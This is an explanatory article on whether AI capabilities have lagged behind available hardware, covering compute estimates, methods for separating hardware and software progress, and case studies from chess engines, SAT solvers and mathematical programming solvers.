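# Whether AI capabilities have lagged behind available hardware

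## What it means for capability to lag hardware

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on hardware, on software (the programs and methods the hardware runs) and, for systems that learn, on data. When a computer first beats a chess champion or writes a passable essay, the machines may only just have become fast enough. Or they may have been fast enough for years before anyone wrote the right program, in which case the capability lagged behind the hardware.

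How far ahead forecasters can predict AI capabilities depends on whether hardware or software limits progress. If hardware is the limit, they can estimate how much computation a capability requires and extend the trend in computer prices to predict when it will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) did this for human-level AI in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing against the view of John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that AI did not need bigger machines. If software is the limit, the price trend gives only the earliest possible date, and by the time somebody writes the program, there may be enough hardware to run many copies of it. AI Impacts calls this situation a hardware overhang (*Hardware overhang*).

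### Units and rules of thumb

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses, or the capacity to do it. Researchers now usually count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. Older writing on AI more often uses a rough unit called MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the exchange that Robin Hanson opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that a machine's MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design. Moravec replied that the standard benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is precise enough for histories in which hardware improves a thousandfold, but not for settling a dispute over one or two years.

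Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model from data. Inference compute is the calculation used to run a finished model or program. For a language model, which handles text in word fragments called tokens, two rules of thumb give both:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) shows why training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much computation, adding about 4 FLOP.

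Training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and running it takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token. With the amount of compute used for training, the owner could run the model on another 60 billion tokens.

The rules leave out the extra work that very long inputs cause. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, only the active parameters count. Chips also run well below their advertised speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, puts typical use in large training runs at 30–50% of the peak. At 30% of its peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, an Nvidia V100 chip would need about 37 days to train the invented model.

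An old machine can have enough FLOP/s to run a model but read its memory too slowly, or have too little memory to hold the model. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) treats the time per token on a single chip as the longer of two times, the time to read all the parameters from memory and the time to do the arithmetic. When a chip serves only a few requests at once, the reading takes longer, so faster arithmetic doesn't reduce the time per token.

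### Three tests for a lag

Software lag is the number of years between when hardware was first sufficient for a capability, given the best software known later, and when someone first demonstrated that capability. The binding constraint is the input (hardware, software or data) that would have brought the capability sooner if only that input had increased. Measuring either directly would require rerunning the past, but there are three reasonable substitutes.

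One way to measure the lag is to run new software on old machines. The experimenter slows a modern program down to the speed of earlier computers and looks for the earliest machine on which it still reaches the old landmark. The software lag is the number of years between that machine and the date the landmark was first reached. This tends to give a minimum, because a better program might later reach the landmark on an even older machine.

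The swap also works the other way, with old software on new machines. The experimenter gives an old program more compute until it matches a modern one, and the factor required is the newer program's compute-equivalent gain. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, did this with Stockfish, a leading chess program. The 2013 version needed about 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version, but good desktop processors had become only about 8 times faster over that period, so better hardware alone would not have closed the gap.

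Running new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware can give different estimates of software progress, because programmers write for the machines they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) points out that some apparent software improvement is really adaptation to bigger computers. In Christiano's hypothetical case, a new chess program can beat an old one using 1% of the old hardware, yet the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up. The gain from software is then a hundredfold at the old level of play and ten-thousandfold at the new one. A forecaster who wants to know what more programming effort would achieve needs to exclude the effect of adaptation.

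Nobody can train a large language model on a 1995 computer and wait for it to finish, so the remaining option is an affordability test. This involves estimating the compute from the rules of thumb, looking up the price of compute in each year, and finding the date when someone could first have paid for it. It is the weakest of the tests because it relies on prices and guesses about budgets, with no running program to check them against, but it applies to any capability whose compute someone can estimate.

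### When the gains do not multiply

Suppose an old and a new program each run on both an old and a new machine, and the score is the number of problems solved per hour. The figures are invented.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 100 |
| New program | 50 | 500 |

The new machine multiplies the score by 10 whichever program it runs, and the new program multiplies it by 5 on either machine, so together they multiply it by 50. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and it is fair to attribute 59% of the progress to hardware and 41% to software.

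Now change two of the numbers.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 40 |
| New program | 20 | 500 |

The total is still a factor of 50. If the new machine comes first, it contributes a factor of 4 and the new program then contributes 12.5, which gives software 65% of the credit. If the program comes first, it contributes a factor of 2 and the machine then contributes 25, which gives software only 18%. Both calculations are correct. The separate upgrades account for a factor of only 4 × 2 = 8, and the remaining factor of about 6 appears only when the new program runs on the new machine, so any rule that credits it to just one of them is arbitrary.

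The binding constraint also depends on the threshold for achieving the capability. If the threshold is 30 problems per hour, hardware is the binding constraint in the second table, because the new machine reaches that rate with the old program, while the new program does not reach it on the old machine. If the threshold is 100, both upgrades are needed.

Real tables can look like the second one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new programs for a standard logic problem on computers from 1999 and 2019. The newer computer raised Grasp, a program from 1996, from 73 solved problems to 76. It raised MapleSat, from 2019, from 77 to 195. Someone who had only the 1999 computer, and only those two programs, would conclude that software had hardly improved in 23 years. (Another modern program, Glucose, did better on the old computer, with 106.)

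Software improvements do not always multiply, even with each other. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a set of changes to language models one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined gave a factor of 7.9. They also found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design grew with the amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally as long as there is compute to exploit them, and further gains then have to wait for more compute. In that model, how much credit algorithms and compute each deserve changes over time.

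### Which hardware counts as available

"Available hardware" can mean the largest machine in the world, the machine a typical researcher had, what a thousand dollars bought, or what someone was willing to pay for. The choice of definition can change the measured lag by two decades.

In chess, for example, Hippke (2020) found in *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish 8 needs only 68 MIPS to play at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, so chess capability lagged hardware if 68 MIPS was available before then.

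The largest machines passed that mark early. The encyclopedia article *Millions of instructions per second* lists the Cray-1 supercomputer at 160 MIPS in 1975. Chess programmers got time on such machines because manufacturers liked the publicity, and the program Cray Blitz was world computer champion in 1983. Ordinary AI researchers had much less computing power. By Moravec's account, the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, then doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. A thousand dollars bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that compute per dollar grew roughly tenfold every four years in that period. Those figures give the following rough dates.

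| Meaning of "available" | 68 MIPS available | Lag before Deep Blue's win in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest machine in the world | By 1975 | At least 22 years |
| What someone was willing to pay for (or lend) | By 1983 | At least 14 years |
| A typical AI researcher's machine | About 1995 | About 2 years |
| What $1,000 bought | About 1997 | About none |

The top rows are the least reliable. A MIPS on a Cray isn't equivalent to a MIPS on a desktop, and Hippke kept memory constant across the simulated machines, which makes very old ones look better than they were. Even for desktops, the unit matters. Hippke's first experiment matched Stockfish to a desktop processor of 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the experiment with measured chess positions per second instead of MIPS, on processors costing under $1,000, and got 1997.

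The lag also depends on which landmark is used. Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, which Moravec estimated was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 at anything else. Desktop programs reached Kasparov's level around 2006. Measured against them, the desktop lag is about nine years. This is arguably the fairer comparison because it uses the same class of machine at both ends.

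Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress follows the median researcher's computer or the best machine any researcher could use. If it follows the median, why not fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? If it follows the best, what was that machine between 1960 and 1990? Moravec answered that AI never had the money for supercomputers, most of which were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would have multiplied their computing power a hundredfold, a gain of about seven years. Powerful machines were also not always usable. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop workstation already gave 20.

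The length of a lag in years also depends on how available hardware is measured. Suppose a better program cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100. Hardware would take eight years to become cheap enough to match that saving at the historical rate for compute per dollar, or 20 to 32 years at the slower rate that AI Impacts reported for around 2011 to 2017, tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The largest installations grow much faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in less than four years. Spending has also grown. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so a developer's budget alone could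 rise a hundredfold in a little over five years.

### Compute spent on development

Running a modern program on an old machine shows that the machine could have run it, but not that anyone at the time could have made it. Chess programs may include stored openings, solved endgames and rules for judging positions that took large computers to produce. Christiano wanted the experiments to exclude these wherever computers of the old period could not have done the work. For example, the developers of Stockfish train the neural networks of version 18 on more than 100 billion positions that another program has evaluated. Version 8, which Hippke tested, had no neural network, but the Stockfish team tests its changes by having versions play large numbers of fast games against each other. This testing also takes compute, and less of it was available in the 1990s.

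*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original papers behind 36 innovations in language models. The published experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP for one training run from the same paper. Unpublished failed attempts would add to that total.

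Barnett's figures also limit the worry. Researchers could have made about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and a quarter needed a negligible number of operations. If compute had been scarcer, researchers might have managed with less than they actually used. Managing with less data is harder, and a faster computer in 1985 would not have supplied the web text that language models learn from.

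A measured lag can depend heavily on whether it is counted from when hardware could run a program or from when hardware could train it. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. With compute per dollar rising tenfold every four years, a budget that buys the robot's computer can buy the training computer twelve years later. A program that appears twelve years after that budget could buy the hardware to run it may therefore have appeared as soon as anyone with the same budget could train it.

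## Chess: modern programs on 1990s computers

Chess suits these tests better than any other domain. Programs have played it since the 1950s, one rating scale covers most of that history, and anyone can download a champion program and slow it down.

Playing strength is measured on the Elo scale, where the difference in points between two players predicts their average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win. In the usual formula, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player has about 1500 points and players at national level have more than 2000. Garry Kasparov peaked at 2851.

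Nearly all strong programs choose their moves by tree search. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, traces the method to a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and stops at some depth. An evaluation function scores each position reached at that depth, usually in fractions of a pawn. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

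A move by one side is called a ply. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give the example of a game in which each player always has ten moves to choose from, so that four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million. Searching deeper through hardware alone therefore takes far more computing power, but software can greatly reduce the amount needed. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as the program finds one reply that refutes it. If the program looks at good moves first, it can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation. Quiescence search follows captures until the exchange is over, so that the program doesn't stop just before it loses its queen. According to Hsu, this multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, yet an early measurement found it worth four extra plies, which would otherwise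 require searching up to a thousand times as many positions. On those figures, the compute-equivalent gain from quiescence search could reach a few hundred.

### Deep Blue

Kasparov lost his match against IBM's Deep Blue 3½–2½ when he resigned the last game on 11 May 1997. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second using 30 general-purpose processors and 480 dedicated chess chips. Hsu, who designed the chips, estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to search one position. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 8 million MIPS at chess, compared with Moravec's estimate of 3 million. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives a speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s, but this presumably covers only the general-purpose processors, and the chess chips supplied most of the computing power.

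Speed had not been enough to beat Kasparov in 1996. He and Deep Blue were level after four games, and then he found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu's team responded by putting as much chess knowledge as possible onto a new chip, with settings the programmers could change between games. They passed up software work that might have made the whole machine two to four times faster. Still, when Hsu wrote about beating the world champion with a desktop computer, he described doing it with a better chip that would search 30 million positions a second.

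### Slowing Stockfish down

For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke played thousands of games between Stockfish 8 and slower copies of itself, with a series of older programs to calibrate the ratings. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions the program could search, then used old benchmarks to convert the search speeds to MIPS, and the MIPS to calendar years. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 needs 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, manages about 70 MIPS.

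The repeat in 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, began from a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a known processor, playing 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is 22.5 seconds a move, enough for 17.5 million positions. Hippke then halved the thinking time again and again, measuring the loss of strength at each step. Some of the results:

| Positions per move | Elo of Stockfish 8 | Points lost in the last halving |
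|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Hippke's graph of these results dates Kasparov's level to 1997, but the table implies an earlier date. A rating of 2850 falls between the table's rows for 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move, at roughly 83,000. At 22.5 seconds a move, that is 3,700 positions a second. Hippke also lists speeds that people had measured for Stockfish 8 on old processors: 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. The 1995 Pentium was therefore already fast enough. If speeds rose steadily between the 386 and the Pentium, a PC could search 3,700 positions a second by about 1993.

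The graph's date seems to come from confusing positions per move with positions per second. Its year scale puts about 200,000 positions a second at 2000 and 100 million at 2022, and a constant growth rate through those points puts 83,000 at 1997. Plotting 83,000 positions a move on that scale, without dividing by the 22.5 seconds per move, would give exactly the published date.

Even the 1993 date assumes quick games. Deep Blue and Kasparov played at about three minutes a move, and with that much time a computer needs to search only 460 positions a second to get through 83,000. The 386 of 1989 was twice as fast as that. But the 2850 rating is relative to programs playing at 22.5 seconds a move, and people also play better with more time. Hsu notes that a computer first beat a grandmaster in a five-minute game in 1977, but none did so in a regulation game until 1988.

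### How far to trust the date

In the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a user reports running Stockfish 6 on a real 486. At 33 MHz it searched 500 to 1,000 positions a second. A late 486-type chip at 133 MHz searched 1,400 to 2,000. By Hippke's table, that speed gives a rating of only about 2680 to 2750 at 22.5 seconds a move. The 1994 date for the 100 MHz machine therefore fails at that pace, though it holds comfortably at three minutes a move.

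Part of the reason is that old processors did less chess work per MIPS. In benchmarks that Hippke quoted in a later discussion, a 150 MHz Pentium searched about 20 positions a second for each MIPS, and a modern processor searched about 47.

In self-play, where a program plays a slightly weaker copy of itself, rating gaps tend to be larger than they are against other opponents. Hippke reports in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that version 13 of Stockfish was about 631 points above version 3 in Stockfish's own tests, but only 379 points above it on a rating list with many different programs. The 2021 table is based entirely on self-play. If it exaggerates the rating losses by the same proportion, Stockfish 8 would play at about 3030 with 83,000 positions a move, and an even older machine would be enough to reach 2850.

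Games against another program suggest that the exaggeration is smaller than that. In the thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, a user reports a match in which a 2020 version of Stockfish, searching about 187,000 positions a move, beat Fruit 2.1 by 70.5–29.5. Fruit was rated just over 2800, so the score implies a rating of about 2950 or slightly more for Stockfish. Hippke's table gives about 3000 for the older Stockfish 8. A participant in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* estimated 2900 to 2950 for Stockfish 11 on a 75 MHz Pentium, which is also close to the table. In *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, someone guessed only 2500 to 2600 for Stockfish 7 with 180,000 positions a move, but had no match to support the figure.

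Limited memory pushes the date later. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already searched so that it need not search them again. Hippke gave this table 1 GB in the first experiment, but a typical 486 had only 4 to 8 MB of memory in total. A slower machine searches fewer positions, though, so it needs a smaller table. Stockfish's guidelines recommend 16 MB for games of about ten seconds a side, in which one modern processor core searches around half a million positions a move. Scaling that down to 83,000 positions a move gives roughly 3 MB, which would have been tight on a 486 but might have fit. Hippke estimated that realistic memory would delay the date by less than a year.

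None of the tests matched the slowed program against a person who could prepare for it. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz played a match against the international master David Levy, who was nominally of comparable strength. Levy had studied the mistakes computers make, and he won 4–0. A modern program has far fewer such weaknesses, but a rating from games against other computers still does not predict how it would do in a match against Kasparov.

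Allowing for all this, ordinary PCs probably became fast enough between 1989 and 1996, with a central guess of 1993, about four years before Deep Blue's win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that PC programs of the day did not pass the best human rating until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. On these estimates, the software lag on desktop computers is about 13 years, with a range of 10 to 17. It may be a little shorter, because the Swedish association that published Rybka's rating was still testing on a 1.2 GHz processor, which was already old by 2006.

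The comparison with Deep Blue is more extreme in compute than in years. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, nearly 500,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs. The two programs require a similar number of instructions per position. The benchmarks above imply 20,000 to 50,000 for Stockfish, and Hsu's figure for Deep Blue is 40,000. IBM used special hardware to make up for most of the difference in positions searched. Hardware was the limit with the software IBM's engineers had, but better software could have removed the need for the special hardware.

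### Old programs on new machines

Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reports that two strong players argued that the only real progress in chess programs over the previous ten years had come from faster computers. If they were right, an old program on a new computer would play as well as a new one.

Hippke wanted to try this with Fritz, the leading PC program of 1997, but could not connect the old version to modern testing tools and used Rebel 6, another leading program of the 1990s, instead. Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games in a first run, so the size of the gap could not be estimated. Hippke then ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13 on a rented cloud server. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which implies a gap of 941 ± 63 Elo points.

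Stockfish 13 has a rating of about 3630 at that speed, so Rebel on the modern machine was playing at about 2689. Its rating on a 90 MHz Pentium in the mid-1990s was 2415. About 200 times the compute had added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine. This percentage is rough because the ratings of 2415 and 3630 come from different lists. If the lists were out of step by up to 100 points, hardware's share could be anywhere from 16% to 28%.

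Over a shorter span, hardware contributed a larger share of the gains. In Hippke's test of Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021, the eightfold increase in desktop speed added 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap on the independent rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's self-play. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but a separate method gives a similar rate of software progress. The newer version's 32-fold compute-equivalent gain amounts to about 54% a year, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) calculates 55% a year from Stockfish's test ratings and a rule for converting speed into Elo.

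Historical records seem to show a much larger role for hardware. Thompson and colleagues collected results for programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, and everything else, including algorithms, accounted for the other 12%. But programs and computers improved in the same years, so the apparent effect of compute in a historical comparison includes gains from software. At 242 points per factor of ten, a 200-fold increase in compute should have given Rebel about 560 points, but it gained half that.

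Hardware and software gains can be hard to separate even within a single year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds very regular progress on the Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress. That year, the association that runs the list moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new version of Rybka came out. The average program on the list gained about 120 points, presumably from the new hardware. Other lists also jumped, though they had not changed computers.

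### Why hardware's share depends on the level of play

Christiano had asked for these experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered a prize of up to $10,000. Christiano wanted to learn how quickly software improves when people put more effort into it, as a guide to what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship.

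Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while running the old software on modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. By this measure, hardware mattered much more. But software looked far more important when Christiano asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015, because the old program could not reach that level with any realistic amount of compute.

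These findings are consistent with Rebel's 23% once we account for diminishing returns. In Hippke's table, halving a very small search lowers Stockfish 8's rating by more than 300 points, while halving the largest search lowers it by only 14. If we plot a program's rating against compute, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. A better program has a higher curve, which also flattens at a higher rating.

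Faster hardware improves a chess program a lot at first, but the gains shrink as compute grows. By the 2020s Rebel was well into the range of small gains, where 200 times the compute added only 274 rating points. Christiano's factor of 50 is how much more compute the old program needs than the new one to match the 1995 champion. The factor is larger at higher ratings, and no amount of compute is enough to take the old program past the rating where it stops improving.

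A toy formula that one of Christiano's commenters proposed reproduces the pattern. Leave out the constants and suppose that

Elo = log(log(compute)) + t

where t is time and stands for steady software progress. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) grows in proportion to t, so hardware adds rating points at a rate of 1/t while software adds them at a constant rate. Hardware dominates early on and software later. The longer the period, the smaller hardware's share, which fits Hippke's estimates of about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25. How soon the curve flattens varies between programs, though. Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained 70 points or more per doubling at search sizes where Stockfish 8 had dropped well below that.

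Christiano thought that someone worried about sudden progress should focus on the factor of 50. With 20 years of extra software progress, a chess project in 1995 could have matched the leader using a fiftieth of the compute. Computing was getting ten times cheaper every four years in the 1990s, so waiting about seven years would have reduced the cost of matching the leader by the same factor.

### The computing behind a modern engine

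The time traveller in that example brings a finished program, which took a lot of computing to develop. Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to play Stockfish's test games, and testing a single change can take tens of thousands of games. By November 2026, they had contributed more than 20,900 years of processor time and played over 10.3 billion games. Assuming a modern core searches 1.5 million positions a second, which is typical, a 75 MHz Pentium would need about 5 million years to do the same work. Only part of this work went into Stockfish 8, which came out in 2016.

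*Estimating Idea Production* fits a model to Stockfish's history in which the pace of improvement is proportional to the number of tests raised to the power of 0.39. Under this model, a project that could run a tenth of the tests would improve at about 40% of the pace, and one that could run a thousandth would improve at about 7%. The link is statistically significant but weaker than one would like, and it might partly run the other way if developers test more when they have promising ideas. A thousandfold cut is also far outside the range of the data. Still, the estimate suggests that some of the 13-year lag was spent waiting for computers on which to develop the software, and not only for ideas.

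Stored openings and solved endgames matter less. Hippke ran both reverse tests without them. The largest endgame collection, covering every position with up to seven pieces, takes up 140 TB and adds only about 50 points.

### Neural networks on slow machines

Chess engines that evaluate positions with a neural network have overtaken the older kind, but they are less suited to old computers. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large network, and found that it lost strength faster than Stockfish 8 as the computer got slower. On a 200 MHz Pentium it would still play at a rating of about 3000, but Stockfish 8 reaches that level with half the compute. The biggest networks would not run on such a machine.

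In 2020, Stockfish adopted a much smaller network designed to run quickly on ordinary processors. Even that was too big for most old PCs. Programmers in the *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* thread pointed out that it took up about 20 MB, while a typical 486 had 4 to 8 MB of memory. One of them suggested shrinking the network to fit and thought that something similar could run even on computers of the 1960s. Another claimed that the network version plays at 2400 after looking at only 500 to 1,000 positions, far better than Stockfish 8 does with several times as many. If both are right, the hardware for champion-level chess existed even earlier than Hippke's experiments imply.

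Training a chess program can take much more hardware than running it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself for nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's custom AI chips generating the games.

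## Logic and optimization solvers: old and new programs on old and new machines

A solver is a program that looks for an answer meeting a list of conditions. Companies use solvers to check chip designs, schedule airline crews and plan production. Hippke simulated old computers to study chess programs, but researchers have tested modern logic solvers on a real machine from 1999. Researchers have also compared old and new optimization solvers on old and new machines. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress in six domains covered both kinds of solver.

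### Satisfiability and clause learning

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, offers alternatives, and at least one of them must hold. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Cara, and has three clauses to meet:

- Ann stays away, or Ben comes.
- Ann stays away, or Cara comes.
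- Ben stays away, or Cara stays away.

Inviting only Ben satisfies all three clauses. Inviting Ann fails because the first two clauses then require both Ben and Cara, which the third forbids. Three guests give only eight combinations to check, but each extra variable doubles the number, and industrial problems can have tens of thousands of variables.

Plain backtracking, in a form that dates from 1962, guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the clauses then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it returns to the last guess and tries the other value. It keeps no record of why the guess failed, so if it assigns values for 20 other guests before it tries Ann, it may reach the same contradiction about Ann, Ben and Cara once for every combination of those 20, up to about a million times.

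Clause learning keeps that record. After the first contradiction, the solver traces which guesses caused it and adds a new clause, "Ann stays away", so it never tries Ann again. It can also jump back past guesses that did not contribute to the failure. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) credits two programs with the breakthrough. Grasp, from 1996, combined learning with the backward jumps, and Chaff, from 2001, made the method fast on very large problems. On formulas for finding faults in hardware designs, the new approach was up to 100 times as fast as any other.

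For some formulas with no solution, the shortest proof that none exists is exponentially longer with plain backtracking than with learned clauses. No fixed speed-up in hardware can make up for that gap. Learned clauses take up memory, however, and a long search produces many of them, so modern solvers regularly delete the less useful ones.

### The Time Leap Challenge

For their Time Leap Challenge, Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 200 problems and 900 seconds per problem. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one had an Intel Xeon from 2019. The old solvers were Grasp, Chaff (2001 version) and siege (2003). The new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat (2019).

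| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 71 to 93 (average 80) |
| New solvers | 77 to 106 (average 94) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The new solver did better in eight of the nine pairings, the exception being MapleSat's loss to siege. But if we count a problem as solved when at least one of a side's three solvers solved it, the two sides tie at 124 problems.

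The new machine alone raised the old solvers' average by 27 problems, and the new software alone raised the average on the old machine by 41, for a total of 68. Together they raised it by 138, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both were present.

Counting solved problems could exaggerate this effect. The difficulty of the problems in the test set follows a bell curve by design, so the same speed-up adds more solved problems near the middle of the curve than at the edges. But the effect remains after a rough correction for this. The new machine moved the old solvers up by about 0.4 standard deviations of a bell curve and the new solvers by about 1.8.

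It is less clear why modern solvers need modern machines. Memory size is an unlikely explanation, because every run had the same 512 MB limit and doubling it made little difference in the cases tested. MapleSat won the main solver contest of 2019 but solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that the causes are its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for current hardware.

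They also ran a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which give the cleanest measure of clause learning because he wrote them in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. Plain backtracking solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while clause learning solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. When a separate program simplified the problems first, plain backtracking solved 45 on the new machine, so better hardware could partly replace clause learning, but only with help from other software.

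The results also suggest that software lagged hardware by roughly six to nine years. With Glucose, a 1999 computer could solve 106 of these problems. None of the pre-2005 solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested solved more than 93, even on the 2019 machine. MiniSat, from 2008, solved 84 on the old machine and 178 on the new one, so it would probably have solved more than 106 on a 2008 computer. The lag could be longer, because a machine from before 1999 might also have been fast enough.

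All these numbers depend on the test set. Problems from the early 1990s were too easy. Glucose, running on modern hardware, solved almost every problem in one collection in under a second. Many recent contest problems were too large for the old machine. Fichte and colleagues chose a set from contests in 2009 and 2012, which leaves out the large problems where modern solvers might have had the biggest advantage. But developers have often used this set to tune their solvers, which favours the newer ones.

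Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, checked for such a bias by running 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 on six contest sets, all on hardware from 2016. Newer solvers generally solved more problems on every set, including the one from 2002, with a jump in performance every three to five years. The team acknowledges that it has a stake in the result, since it develops solvers and organizes the contests. It also cites a study in which contest winners from 2016 to 2020 did almost no better than MiniSat on a related optimization problem.

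### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when costs and limits are simple sums. For example, a refinery with fixed capacity can use it to decide how much of each kind of crude oil to buy at fixed prices. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

A mixed-integer solver usually starts by ignoring the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. If the best plan then uses 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4. It keeps splitting, and drops any version that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. This is called branch and bound. Cutting planes are extra constraints that reduce the splitting by excluding the fractional answer without excluding any whole-number one.

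Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software separately. They ran an old version of the commercial solver CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The desktop processor was about 20 times as fast, or about 10 times with all its cores busy. They then compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem, using the modern machine for both. The new software was about 9 times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying by the 20-fold hardware gain gives a total speedup of about 180 for linear problems and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones.

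Koch and colleagues think these averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms. The averages cover only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day, which in the mixed-integer tests meant 105 out of 339. One standard collection of 240 problems includes 149 that none of the old solvers could solve in a day on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these (a geometric mean). A speed-up could be calculated by counting each failure as taking the full time limit, but the result would depend on the limit chosen. For the whole collection, a one-hour limit gives a factor of 37, and a 24-hour limit gives 335.

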